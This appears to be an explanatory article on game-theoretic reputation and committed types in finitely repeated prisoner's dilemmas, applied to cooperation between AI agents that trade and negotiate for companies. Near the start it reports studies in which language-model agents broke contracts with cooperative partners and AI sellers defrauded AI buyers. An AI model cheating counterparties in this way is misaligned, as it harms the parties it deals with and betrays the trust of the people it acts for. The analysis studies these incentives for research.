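# Committed types and cooperation among AI agents

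## Repeated dilemmas and uncertainty about the other player

In game theory, a committed type is a possible kind of player that follows a fixed plan whatever its payoff. Economists added such players to their models in the early 1980s to explain why people often cooperate over long dealings in which, according to standard theory, each side should cheat from the start. The puzzle now also matters in practice for AI agents, which are programs that run on large language models and buy, sell or negotiate on someone's behalf.

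Suppose a restaurant chain's agent has agreed with a food supplier's agent on ten weekly deliveries, and both agents know there will be no more after that. In any week, the supplier's agent can send worse goods than it promised, and the chain's agent can find an excuse to withhold part of the payment. Either trick is profitable that week, whatever the other side does. Each agent acts for its own deployer, meaning the company that can replace or reconfigure it, and the sums are too small to justify going to court. Ten weeks of honest dealing would suit both companies well, but it is not obvious that either agent should deal honestly even once.

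Agents already trade on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long marketplace in the company's San Francisco office, agents bargained for 69 employees without human intervention and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees handed over the goods themselves, so the agents had no chance to cheat on delivery. In Sajja and Zimmermann's *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents acting as a customer and a supplier negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out themselves over several simulated weeks. They broke the contract against cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, and went on doing so when the terms became easier to meet. Instructions or institutional incentives against cheating reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents earned markedly less. In the repeated markets of *LLM-Agent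 Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI sellers got away with widespread fraud because AI buyers looked mostly at prices. These results suggest that AI agents give in to the temptation to cheat that game theory describes. They are not evidence that agents reason like the players in game theory, because the agents in the last study did not behave as the standard strategic model predicts.

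### The dilemma and its last round

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) describes one round of such a game with two numbers, a and b. The table lists the supplier's payoff first.

| | Customer cooperates | Customer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier cooperates** | 1, 1 | b, a |
| **Supplier defects** | a, b | 0, 0 |

A lone defector gets a, which is above 1, and a lone cooperator gets b, which is below 0. The payoffs also satisfy a + b < 2, so players who take turns cheating each other average (a + b)/2 per round, less than the 1 each would get if both always cooperated. All the worked examples from here on use a = 1.5 and b = −0.5. With these values, defection yields half a point more than cooperation whatever the other player does: 1.5 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −0.5 against a defector. So both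 defect and get 0, when each could have had 1. An agent needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out.

If two agents face the dilemma once a week for ten weeks, backward induction, which reasons from the last round to the first, predicts that both will defect every week, even though the threat of retaliation might seem to deter cheating. In week ten there is no future to protect, so both agents defect. Nothing they do in week nine can change that, so only week nine's own payoff matters, and it also favours defection. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Economists use the term unravelling for the way the first defection moves to earlier and earlier rounds as players anticipate each other. Each agent would have received a total of 10 from ten weeks of cooperation, but the theory predicts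 a total of 0.

Each step back requires more knowledge than the one before. In week ten the supplier's agent defects because it maximises its own payoff. To defect in week nine for the same reason, it must also be sure that the customer's agent is a payoff maximiser and will therefore defect in week ten regardless. In week eight it must also be sure that the customer's agent is sure that the supplier's agent is a payoff maximiser. By week one, the argument requires nine levels of such knowledge. Game theorists cover every level by assuming common knowledge, meaning that both players know that both maximise their payoffs, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

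Theorists disagree about whether even common knowledge of rationality ensures that players follow backward induction. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) examines a related game in which players take turns and each can end the game on their turn. By backward induction, the first player should end it immediately. If the first player continues instead, the second has some reason to doubt that the first is rational, or that the first thinks the second is. The players may then no longer share the belief in each other's rationality that the argument requires. The economist Ken Binmore raised a similar doubt in 1987, and later considered it generally accepted that rational players need not follow backward induction after someone has departed from it. The game theorist Robert Aumann replied with a formal argument that nobody will depart from it if rationality is common knowledge at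 the start.

For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, the same outcome follows from another argument, which does not depend on what players would believe after a surprise. A pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its own plan alone. Suppose that two plans lead to some cooperation. After the last week in which either agent cooperates, both earn 0. An agent that cooperates in that week could instead defect then and in every later week. It would gain half a point that week and could not fall below 0 later, so the plans are not an equilibrium. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, gives a version of this argument and concludes that defection throughout is the only outcome that any Nash equilibrium allows. The argument assumes that each agent correctly foresees the other's plan, but two agents from different companies that have never dealt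 with each other have little basis for predicting each other's plans.

Human players do not behave as the theory predicts. When the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in 1950, the players did not settle into constant defection. Commenting on the draft, John Nash remarked that people cannot be expected to reason back through a hundred moves. In many later experiments, both players cooperated for at least some time and earned more than they would have in equilibrium. Kreps and colleagues look for an explanation of this cooperation that keeps the players fully rational and changes only what they know.

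### When nobody knows the last round

The prediction of constant defection depends heavily on the agents knowing when the contract will end. Suppose that after every week there is a fixed chance p that the contract runs for another week, and that both agents play *grim trigger*, which means they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating expects a total payoff of 1 + p + p² + …, which is 1/(1 − p). An agent that cheats gets 1.5 at once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 1/(1 − p) ≥ 1.5, or p ≥ 1/3. If cheating yields a instead of 1.5, the threshold is (a − 1)/a. Two payoff-maximising agents can therefore keep cooperating even when the contract is more likely than not to end after the current week.

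It matters that the chance of continuing stays constant. Rasmusen contrasts this case with a game that will end at some uncertain date before a fixed limit. In that game, the longest possible future shrinks over time, and backward induction can start from the limit if both players know it. However, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

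Removing the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma makes cooperation possible but doesn't give anyone a reason to expect it. Under what economists call the folk theorem, an endless game between patient players has equilibria with almost any division of the gains, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended this result to players who value the present somewhat above the future. Defecting forever is also an equilibrium of the endless prisoner's dilemma.

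*Tit-for-tat* is a milder plan than grim trigger. It cooperates in the first round and afterwards does whatever the other player did in the previous round. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Yet a payoff maximiser would not always carry it out. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake, they then take turns defecting, and the injured player would often have done better to ignore the mistake. A program that can only play tit-for-tat retaliates anyway, which gives an opponent that knows this more reason not to cheat it.

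Both plans make their player a conditional cooperator, one that cooperates only as long as the other does. An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever the other does, so a payoff-maximising partner has no reason not to defect. Sajja and Zimmermann make the same distinction for contracts. Their "rational complier" always honours the contract, while their "rational conditional complier" honours it until it sees a breach and then, much like a grim-trigger player, permanently treats the other as an exploiter.

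### Types, beliefs and reputation

When the players know which round is the last, always defecting is the only equilibrium outcome, but it is a poor plan against some opponents. Over ten weeks with a tit-for-tat supplier, a customer that always defects earns a total of 1.5 from one successful cheat followed by nine weeks of mutual defection. A customer that cooperates for nine weeks and defects in the tenth earns 10.5. What the customer's agent should do therefore depends on what kind of supplier it thinks it is facing.

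A *type* is one of the kinds of player that the other might be. The payoff-maximising type, which the literature often calls rational, maximises the sum of its own payoffs. A committed type, which the literature also calls behavioural, irrational or crazy, follows its plan regardless. Kreps and colleagues mention that a committed type could be a player with no other strategy available, or one whose own payoffs make the plan its best option. Their results hold on both readings, which is useful for thinking about AI systems, where a plan could come from a hard-coded rule or a trained preference. The *type space* lists the types together with the beliefs that each holds about the others. It includes beliefs because uncertainty can arise at any level of beliefs about beliefs. For example, an agent may be certain that its partner maximises payoff but unsure whether the partner knows of that certainty.

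The *prior* is the probability of each type before play begins; for the committed type, call the current probability q. Bayes' rule says how q should move with the evidence. Imagine a hundred suppliers, ten of them committed to tit-for-tat and ninety payoff maximisers, so that q = 0.1, and suppose that in the first week half of the payoff maximisers would deliver honestly. Then 55 honest deliveries arrive, ten of them from committed suppliers. A customer that receives an honest delivery should raise q to 10/55, about 0.18. In general, if a payoff maximiser cooperates with probability x in a round in which the committed type would surely cooperate, an observed cooperation changes q to

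q / (q + (1 − q)x).

If the payoff maximisers all cooperate, x is 1 and q stays at 0.1, because the customer learns nothing from cooperation that both types would have shown. A defection in the same round drops q to 0, because the committed type would never have defected.

A player's *reputation* is q, the probability that others currently give to its being the committed type. A payoff maximiser can have a reputation and profit from it. If the customer's agent keeps cooperating as long as it thinks it may be facing tit-for-tat, a payoff-maximising supplier does well to behave like tit-for-tat until close to the end. Such a player is an *imitator*. Fudenberg and Maskin describe imitators as having an interest in their reputation for possible "irrationality".

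Once beliefs matter, an equilibrium has to specify them along with the players' plans. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) proposed the concept that most of this literature uses. A *sequential equilibrium*, as the economist Giacomo Bonanno describes it, consists of a plan for every player and a belief for every point at which someone must move. At each of those points, the plan must be the best way to continue given the belief held there. The beliefs must also fit the plans. According to *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987), beliefs come from Bayes' rule as long as play follows the plans. After a move that no plan allowed, Bayes' rule does not determine a belief. Theorists then calculate the beliefs for nearby plans in which every move has some small probability, and let those probabilities shrink to zero.

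Suppose it is week nine of ten, both agents have cooperated so far, and the customer's agent believes the supplier plays tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise maximises its own payoff. A payoff-maximising supplier will defect in both remaining weeks, since the customer's agent will defect in week ten whatever happens. If the customer's agent cooperates now and defects next week, it earns 2.5 against tit-for-tat and −0.5 against the payoff maximiser, an expected 3q − 0.5. If it defects now, it earns 1.5 against tit-for-tat and 0 against the payoff maximiser, an expected 1.5q. Cooperating now is better when q exceeds one third. So an agent that maximises only its own payoff may cooperate one round before a known end, which it would not do if payoff maximisation were common knowledge.

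### Three positions

A threshold of one third is high, but it applies when two weeks remain. The most optimistic position is that in a long game, a small chance that the other player is a committed type is enough to sustain cooperation. It rests on the 1982 proof by Kreps and colleagues that if players think there is a small chance the other is playing tit-for-tat, defection is confined to a limited number of rounds, however long the game. A more demanding position is that cooperation lasts only where a sizeable minority of players really is committed. A third position is that changing the rules works better than relying on anyone's type. *CoopEval* (2026) tests repetition, mediation and contracts as ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) argues for contracts because AI agents, which people can start and shut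 down at will, may have no stable reputation to lose.

The disagreement is partly about which committed types lead a payoff maximiser to cooperate, and how long a reputation survives when everyone knows that imitators have reason to maintain it. The rest is about whether AI agents can be committed types. A model that keeps a contract in one test and breaks it in the next may not be a committed type in any useful sense, and a deployer can later retrain or replace an agent that was committed. A trading partner also cannot see inside the agent it deals with. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, listed commitment among the main capabilities that cooperation requires and suggested that trusted hardware and cryptography might help provide it. How far the 1982 result applies to AI agents depends on whether anyone can build a committed cooperator, keep it committed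 and prove its commitment to an outsider.

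## The case that a small chance of a committed type is enough

The 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues differs from the ordinary repeated dilemma in one respect. One of the two players might be committed to tit-for-tat, and the other cannot tell. In the supply contract, let the supplier's agent be the player in doubt. With probability q it can only play tit-for-tat, and otherwise it is a payoff maximiser. It knows which of the two it is. The customer's agent knows only q, and is certainly a payoff maximiser itself. Both know when the contract ends, see every past move and add up their payoffs without discounting later rounds. (From here on, "supplier" and "customer" stand for their agents.)

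In its strongest form, the optimistic position is that even if every supplier in this market were a payoff maximiser, a long contract would still run honestly until shortly before its end, provided that customers could not rule out commitment. Suppliers would behave honestly because they would be imitating a committed type, whether or not any supplier of that type existed.

### A contract with three rounds

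Suppose the contract covers three deliveries and q is 0.4. The following plans form a sequential equilibrium. In round 1 everyone cooperates. In round 2 the customer and a tit-for-tat supplier cooperate, but a payoff-maximising supplier defects. In round 3 the customer and the payoff-maximising supplier defect.

The payoff-maximising supplier imitates tit-for-tat in round 1 and defects from round 2 on. It earns 1 in round 1, 1.5 in round 2 and 0 in round 3, for a total of 2.5. If it defected in round 1, it would earn 1.5 but reveal that it isn't playing tit-for-tat, which never opens with a defection. The customer would then defect in both remaining rounds, and the supplier's total would stay at 1.5. If the supplier waited until round 3 to defect, its total would be 2, because the customer defects in that round whatever has happened.

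The customer's last move is easy, since defection always pays more in the final round. That leaves four plans to compare.

| Customer's moves in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Total against tit-for-tat | Total against the imitator | Expected total at q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Cooperate, defect, defect | 2.5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Defect, cooperate, defect | 2.5 | 1 | 1.6 |
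| Defect, defect, defect | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best plan that opens with cooperation is worth 1.7, compared with 1.6 for the best plan that opens with defection. A customer following the defection plan cheats in round 1, accepts the retaliation in round 2 and, if the supplier really is tit-for-tat, cheats it again in round 3.

Both kinds of supplier cooperate in round 1, so the customer learns nothing and q is still 0.4 when round 2 begins. The customer then faces the same choice as in week nine of the ten-week contract, where cooperation was better if q exceeded one third. At 0.4, cooperating once more and then defecting is worth 0.7, while defecting at once is worth 0.6. The customer therefore cooperates in round 2 as well, although it thinks the supplier will probably cheat it.

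The threshold for other payoffs follows in the same way. Cooperating and then defecting is worth q(1 + a) + (1 − q)b, while defecting at once is worth qa. The terms in a cancel, because the customer can cheat a tit-for-tat supplier successfully once in either case, now or in the last round. Cooperation is better when q + (1 − q)b > 0, which means

q > −b/(1 − b).

This threshold depends on how much the customer loses by cooperating alone, compared with what it gains from an extra round of mutual cooperation if the supplier is tit-for-tat. The size of the temptation does not affect the threshold.

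At q = 0.4, the same pattern is an equilibrium for a contract of any length, with each additional round adding a round of mutual cooperation at the start. Over ten weeks, the imitator would deliver honestly for eight weeks, cheat in the ninth and earn 9.5. The customer's expected payoff would be 8.7. If it were common knowledge that the supplier was not committed, each would get 0.

The customer's mistaken belief that commitment is possible benefits the customer as well as the imitator. Against an imitator, the customer earns 7.5 points over the ten weeks, gaining one point in each of eight honest rounds and losing half a point in the ninth.

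### Why payoff maximisers imitate

In the ten-week contract with q = 0.4, the customer cannot, in equilibrium, expect a payoff-maximising supplier to defect from the start, as it would in the ordinary game. If it did, a single honest delivery would convince it that the supplier was tit-for-tat, because it would expect no payoff maximiser to make one. The customer would then cooperate through week nine. A payoff-maximising supplier that foresaw this could earn 9.5 by delivering honestly for eight weeks and cheating in the ninth, against 1.5 for cheating straight away, so the customer's expectation would be wrong.

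Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives the same reasoning for the *chain-store game*, which is closely related to this one. An established firm meets a series of possible competitors one at a time, and it might be a tough type that fights everyone who enters. If an ordinary firm were expected never to fight, then fighting the first entrant would convince the remaining competitors that the firm was tough, and they would all stay out.

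Imitation works even on a customer that suspects it. Rasmusen (2005) points out in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* that the customer has no reason to care whether the supplier is committed or only pretending, so long as the pretence continues. A reputation of 0.1 means the customer is 90 per cent sure that it is dealing with an imitator. It may still want to cooperate today, because it expects the imitator to keep pretending today.

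Rasmusen illustrates how small the chance can be with a game of 10,001 rounds in which the other player has a 0.01 probability of being committed to grim trigger. Each player gets 5 in a round if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator loses 5. In the worst case, an uncommitted opponent defects in every round. A player that cooperates until the last round, or until the opponent defects, loses 5 in total against this opponent but gets 50,010 against grim trigger. Its expected payoff is 495.15, compared with 0.1 for a player that always defects. An uncommitted opponent could do better by imitating grim trigger than by defecting from the start, which makes cooperation even more attractive.

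Rasmusen does not present this example as an equilibrium, because each player's best plan keeps changing as the other adjusts. The example does explain why a player cooperates in the first round, since it risks one bad round for a small chance of ten thousand good ones. It is also easier to analyze than the 1982 model in one way, because a player that defects against grim trigger to see how it responds loses all future cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, the player can restore cooperation by accepting one bad round. It therefore has less to lose by defecting as a test, and a proof for tit-for-tat has to account for such tests.

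### The proof

In their *Journal of Economic Theory* article, Kreps and colleagues do not describe an equilibrium in full, and they write that play near the end is very complex. The three-round example suggests why. With two rounds left, the customer will cooperate only if its belief is at least one third. If that belief began at 0.1, it can reach one third only if about 78 per cent of imitators would have defected by then. Some imitators must therefore defect earlier while others keep cooperating, each with the right probability, and the customer must be willing to cooperate in the meantime.

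The proof establishes limits that hold in every sequential equilibrium, rather than solving for all this. Below, n is the number of rounds left, including the current one, and q is the customer's current belief.

1. Once it is common knowledge that the supplier is a payoff maximiser, both sides defect in every remaining round and earn 0. This is ordinary backward induction.

2. If the customer defected in the previous round, the supplier defects in this one. A tit-for-tat supplier has no choice. A payoff maximiser that cooperated here would expose itself, since tit-for-tat could not have done so. It would earn less in this round and nothing afterwards.

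3. If the customer cooperated in the previous round, or the game has just begun, it can expect at least qn + b from the rest of the game. One plan open to it is to cooperate until the supplier defects and then to defect for good. Against tit-for-tat, this plan earns 1 in each of the n rounds. Against a payoff maximiser, the worst it can bring is b, from cooperating alone once. The average of the two is qn + (1 − q)b, which is more than qn + b because b is negative. The customer's equilibrium plan must do at least as well as this simple one.

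4. If the customer defected in the previous round, it can expect at least q(n − 1) + 2b. It can make peace by cooperating now, which earns it b because the supplier is about to retaliate. Both kinds of supplier retaliate, so the customer's belief stays at q. It then has n − 1 rounds left and has just cooperated, which guarantees it a further q(n − 1) + b.

5. A payoff-maximising supplier can expect at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a, because it could simply play tit-for-tat to the end. The customer does no worse against a supplier that does this than against one that follows its equilibrium plan, so the customer still gets at least q(n − 1) + 2b. A tit-for-tat player answers every defection with one of its own and so is never more than one successful cheat behind its opponent. The supplier's total is therefore at most a − b below the customer's.

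6. While more than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain, a payoff-maximising supplier plays tit-for-tat with certainty. It already retaliates after a defection, so the only open question is what it does after the customer has cooperated. Defecting would bring at most a now and nothing later. Cooperating brings at least b now and at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a over the n − 1 rounds that follow. Cooperating is better when q(n − 2) + 4b − a > a, and solving this for n gives the condition.

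Step 2 of the argument relies on a supplier that can only play tit-for-tat. If the supplier can make other moves but prefers tit-for-tat, the proof takes slightly more work.

With a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, the expression in step 6 equals 5/q + 2. At q = 0.1, the imitator is certain to behave like tit-for-tat as long as more than 52 rounds remain. With 60 rounds left, it could get at most 1.5 by defecting and would get at least 2.3 by cooperating. At q = 0.01, the threshold is 502 rounds. With weekly deliveries, the final phase, when this behavior is no longer certain, lasts a year at q = 0.1 and almost ten years at q = 0.01. Until then, both kinds of supplier act alike, so the customer's belief does not change.

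### Why the ceiling does not grow

That formula does not include the total length of the game. A supplier considering cheating compares a gain of at most a with a loss that grows by at least q for each remaining round, so whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how many rounds remain. Extending a contract from 100 rounds to 1,000 adds 900 rounds at the start, where an exposed supplier has most to lose, and leaves the last 52 as uncertain as before. Unravelling still starts from the final round, but it cannot go back past the point where the supplier's reputation is worth more than one successful cheat.

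This argument covers the supplier, but the customer might still defect early on. If the supplier is certain to retaliate, the customer loses points by doing so. A customer that defects once and then returns to cooperation gets a + b over two rounds instead of 2. It loses 2 − a − b, or 1 point with the example's values, plus another point for each further round of mutual defection.

Some equilibria may contain such defections all the same. The agents might, for example, have settled on plans in which the customer defects in round 5 and gets a worse deal in the final phase if it fails to. However, the final phase has a fixed length, so there is a limit to what the customer can gain or lose in it. That puts a limit on how many costly defections it will accept beforehand. In step 7 of the proof, Kreps and colleagues put their number below

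(2a − 5b + 2q)/(qm),

where q is now the prior and m is the smaller of 2 − a − b and 1. Each early defection provokes one retaliation and so spoils at most two rounds. Twice this number, plus the length of the final phase, is therefore a ceiling on the rounds in which anyone defects. With the example's payoffs the ceiling is 16/q + 6, which comes to 166 rounds at q = 0.1 and 1,606 at q = 0.01.

| Prior q | The imitator is certain to play tit-for-tat while more than this many rounds remain | Ceiling on the number of rounds with any defection |
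|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14.5 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 52 | 166 |
| 0.01 | 502 | 1,606 |

With a prior of 0.1, both sides cooperate in at least 834 rounds of a 1,000-round contract and at least 9,834 rounds of a 10,000-round contract. For any prior above zero, the average payoff per round approaches that of full cooperation as the contract gets longer. If the prior is exactly zero, the average payoff is 0 for a contract of any length.

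### Every equilibrium, and the better ones

The result is most impressive because the ceiling holds in every sequential equilibrium. Permanent defection is always an equilibrium of the endless game, but in the 1982 model it stops being one once the game is long enough. Even players that start with the most pessimistic expectations consistent with equilibrium cooperate most of the time.

The ceiling does not determine when the defections occur. They could come in the final phase, or some could be scattered over the early rounds. People often summarise the result as unbroken cooperation until near the end. That is the claim of step 8, and it applies only to equilibria that are not *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that no other sequential equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. If an equilibrium includes a defection before the final phase, the players could leave out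 that defection and keep their later play as it was. This would also be an equilibrium, and a better one for them. In equilibria that are not Pareto-dominated, nobody defects while more than 1 + (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain. At q = 0.1 this bound is 53 rounds, so nobody defects in the first 947 rounds of a 1,000-round contract.

The model does not force players to choose an equilibrium that passes the test. Two agents whose deployers both want the contract to go well might be expected to find one, but that is a further assumption about how agents settle on their plans, and it is not part of the proof. The assumption matters a great deal for a contract of 150 rounds at q = 0.1, but little for a very long one, where even the bad equilibria are mostly cooperative. At 150 rounds, the general ceiling of 166 allows defection in every round, whereas the first 97 rounds are all honest in the better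 equilibria.

### How loose the bounds are

None of these guarantees is useful for the ten-week contract. With ten rounds left, step 6 applies only if q, the probability that the supplier is committed, is above 5/8, which is not a small chance. Yet eight weeks of honest dealing is an equilibrium at q = 0.4, as shown above.

The gap exists partly because the guarantees have to cover the worst equilibrium as well as the best, and partly because the proof allows for the least favourable case at almost every step. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are not tight and need further work. In their example, a = 1.5, b = −1, and the customer is certain that the supplier plays tit-for-tat, so q = 1. The formula in step 8 then rules out defection only while more than ten rounds remain, although defection should occur only in the last round.

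The exact result for the chain-store game is much more favourable. Wolitzky shows that the final phase lasts log q/log π rounds, where q is the prior probability of the committed type and π is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the payoffs. If π is one half, a prior of 0.1 gives a final phase of about three rounds and a prior of 0.01 gives about seven. Making the prior ten times smaller therefore adds about three rounds, whereas in the bound for the dilemma it makes the final phase almost ten times as long. Rasmusen cites an unpublished model of the same kind by Robert Wilson, one of the 1982 paper's four authors. In that model, the established firm fights off entrants until seven periods from the end, although the chance of the unusual type is only 0.008.

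These figures make it plausible that small doubts can matter in games of ordinary length, but they do not carry over directly to the supply contract. Each entrant in the chain-store game cares only about its own round, so it has no reputation to exploit and no future dealings to protect. But the customer in the dilemma plans ahead as carefully as the supplier does, and can defect in one round to be better informed in the next.

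### When both sides know that nobody is committed

So far the customer has been unsure whether the supplier is committed. Kreps and colleagues also consider a case in which the customer has found out that the supplier is a payoff maximiser, but the supplier does not know whether the customer has found out. The supplier then plays tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping that the customer is still in doubt. The customer acts as if it were, because the supplier will go on cooperating only as long as it thinks the customer may be in doubt. The two therefore cooperate even though both know that neither is committed.

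The uncertainty can also be one level higher. The supplier may know that the customer has found out it is uncommitted, while the customer is unsure whether the supplier knows this. The supplier still tries to deceive the customer, even though it knows it cannot, and the customer still plays along, hoping the supplier has not noticed. According to Kreps and colleagues, more levels can be added indefinitely. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it is not common knowledge that the supplier is uncommitted. They state these extensions without writing out the proofs.

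The claim that nobody need be committed can go no further than this. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, and agents from two companies will rarely satisfy it when they first meet. But the length of the contract also matters. Backward induction over ten weeks uses only nine levels of knowledge about knowledge, so a doubt at the twentieth level cannot sustain cooperation in a ten-week contract, though it might in a longer one.

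Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Reputation Without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, show that the construction works even if no one suspects a supplier of irrationally following a rule against its own interest. For any committed type they construct a "twin", which maximises the sum of its own payoffs like everyone else but has unusual beliefs about what those payoffs are. Given these beliefs, following the committed plan is its only reasonable choice. The ordinary payoff maximisers face the same strategic situation whether they suspect a tit-for-tat player or its twin, so they behave in the same way.

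The beliefs matter because changed payoffs alone are not enough. A player that knows it likes cooperating more than the dilemma's payoffs suggest becomes an unconditional cooperator, and a small chance of meeting an unconditional cooperator does not change how a payoff maximiser plays this game. The twin of a tit-for-tat player is unsure of its own payoffs. It also thinks its choices make a real difference only if its opponent is one of several improbable kinds, so it plans for those.

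Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that their construction requires the players to consider it possible that the payoffs are quite different from those of the dilemma. If all the possible payoffs are close enough to the original ones, defection throughout is again the only sequential equilibrium, however long the game is. Long games also need many additional types to specify the twin's beliefs. The construction answers the objection that the 1982 result depends on irrationality, but it is hard to imagine a real trading partner with such beliefs. It is much simpler to suspect that a supplier plays tit-for-tat because somebody programmed it to.

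### Where the doubt comes from

The model takes the prior probability of a committed type as given, so its result is only as good as the reason for holding that prior. Rasmusen finds it reasonable to suppose that the world contains a few tit-for-tat players, particularly among consumers, who are under less evolutionary pressure than firms. He also explains that the prior should be small because a model in which most players were committed to tit-for-tat would assume away the problem of explaining cooperation. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, tries to derive the uncertainty about types instead of assuming it, by adding payoff maximisers to an evolutionary model of the finitely repeated dilemma.

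The belief that some suppliers are committed is hard to sustain if none are and customers can learn from one contract to the next. Suppose a customer signs a series of three-round contracts, each with a different supplier, and none of the suppliers is committed. Each supplier delivers honestly in round 1 and cheats in round 2. After enough contracts, the customer has good reason to lower q from its initial 0.4, and once q drops below one third, the customer stops cooperating in round 2. Suppliers that expect this no longer gain from being honest in round 1. The 1982 proof covers a single contract with a given prior, so it does not rule out this decline. Committed suppliers would slow or stop the decline if there were enough of them for customers to meet one occasionally.

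## The case that a sizeable committed minority is needed

If customers wrongly believe that some suppliers are committed, that belief fades as they complete one short contract after another. Suppliers who were imitating commitment then lose their reason to deliver honestly. On the more demanding view, cooperation in such a market therefore lasts only if a sizeable share of the players really is committed. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people play a short repeated dilemma many times with changing partners.

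### Four hundred games in twenty days

Most laboratory sessions end after an hour or two, too soon to show how far unravelling will go. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) instead brought the same people back on twenty consecutive weekdays. They recruited 113 participants through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each day the participants played twenty games of ten rounds, with a new random and anonymous partner for every game. Ninety-four people completed at least 18 days, playing an average of 375 games each.

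In each round, both players got 5 points if they both cooperated and 3 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1. Points translated directly into pay. Subtracting 3 from every payoff and halving the result gives a = 2 and b = −1, so the temptation to cheat and the loss from cooperating alone are both larger than in the supply contract.

On the first day, players cooperated in more than 80 per cent of their round 1 choices. Over the next few days, cooperation increased in the early rounds and fell in rounds 9 and 10, as players tried to defect before their partners did. This unravelling did not continue. The distribution of the round in which players first defected changed significantly from each day to the next until day 7, but not after that. Cooperation over all rounds stayed above 84 per cent throughout the experiment.

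To find out who was still cooperating, Mao and colleagues compared each person's play with eleven plans. Ten were *threshold plans*, in which a player cooperates as long as the partner does until a set round, and then defects regardless. The eleventh was grim trigger, which never defects first. By day 7, these plans accounted for more than 99 per cent of play. Fifty-eight people had started out cooperatively and moved to earlier and earlier thresholds. The other 36, nearly 40 per cent, played grim trigger in at least 80 per cent of their games from day 7 onwards. The researchers call them resilient cooperators. They are the nearest thing in this experiment to committed types, and they earned significantly less than the others on every day after the first. (The deployer of a committed AI agent would face a similar cost.)

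Two other findings support the figure of 40 per cent. Between 15 and 20 per cent of games had no defection, which requires two resilient cooperators to meet. If they make up 40 per cent of the population, random pairing should bring two of them together 16 per cent of the time. In a survey at the end, 38 people reported that they had deliberately cooperated as long as their partner did, and 33 of them were among the 36.

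Had the experiment lasted only one day, it would have counted too many people as committed, because many who looked committed on the first day later gave up. One participant, who wrote that "it became evident that I was only being cheated over and over again", began defecting at first in round 10, then in round 9 and finally in round 8.

### Why the 1982 guarantee does not apply

In the model of Kreps and colleagues, an imitator is certain to play tit-for-tat as long as more than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain, where q is the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat. With a = 2 and b = −1, this threshold equals 8/q + 2. Since q cannot exceed 1, the threshold is at least 10, so the guarantee never applies in a ten-round game, even for a player who is sure that the partner plays tit-for-tat. If q were 0.4, it would apply only while more than 22 rounds remained.

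This does not refute the theory. The bound is loose, and it shows only when cooperation is certain, not that players will defect in shorter games. For the same reason, the high level of cooperation in the experiment does not count as a success for the 1982 proof. The participants also played hundreds of games and could revise their beliefs after each one, which the proof does not cover.

### How many committed players are enough

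Everything reported so far about the twenty-day experiment is observed behaviour. The claim that about 10 per cent of players must be committed comes from a simulation. Mao and colleagues programmed 100 artificial players, some of which always played grim trigger. The rest were payoff maximisers that learned from experience, by a rule that economists call smoothed fictitious play:

1. Each payoff maximiser keeps a count of the plans that its past opponents have used.
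2. It treats these counts as a description of the whole population and works out what each of the eleven plans would earn on average.
3. It chooses its next plan at random, with better-paying plans more likely.

When no player was committed, the payoff maximisers defected earlier and earlier until, within 400 games, they were defecting from round 1. When 40 per cent were committed, most payoff maximisers settled on a first defection in round 8, 9 or 10, and this pattern lasted for at least 4,000 games, ten times the length of the experiment. The results changed sharply at a committed share of about 10 per cent. Cooperation among payoff maximisers eventually disappeared below that share, while above it the round of first defection rose steeply as the share increased.

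A calculation shows how committed players can stop unravelling. Suppose 40 per cent of players are committed to grim trigger and all the others plan to start defecting in the same round. A payoff maximiser can start defecting one round before them, or wait until round 10 in the hope of meeting a committed player. The table gives the maximiser's expected total in the rescaled points, where mutual cooperation is worth 1.

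| Round in which the others first defect | Total from defecting one round earlier | Total from waiting until round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.8 |

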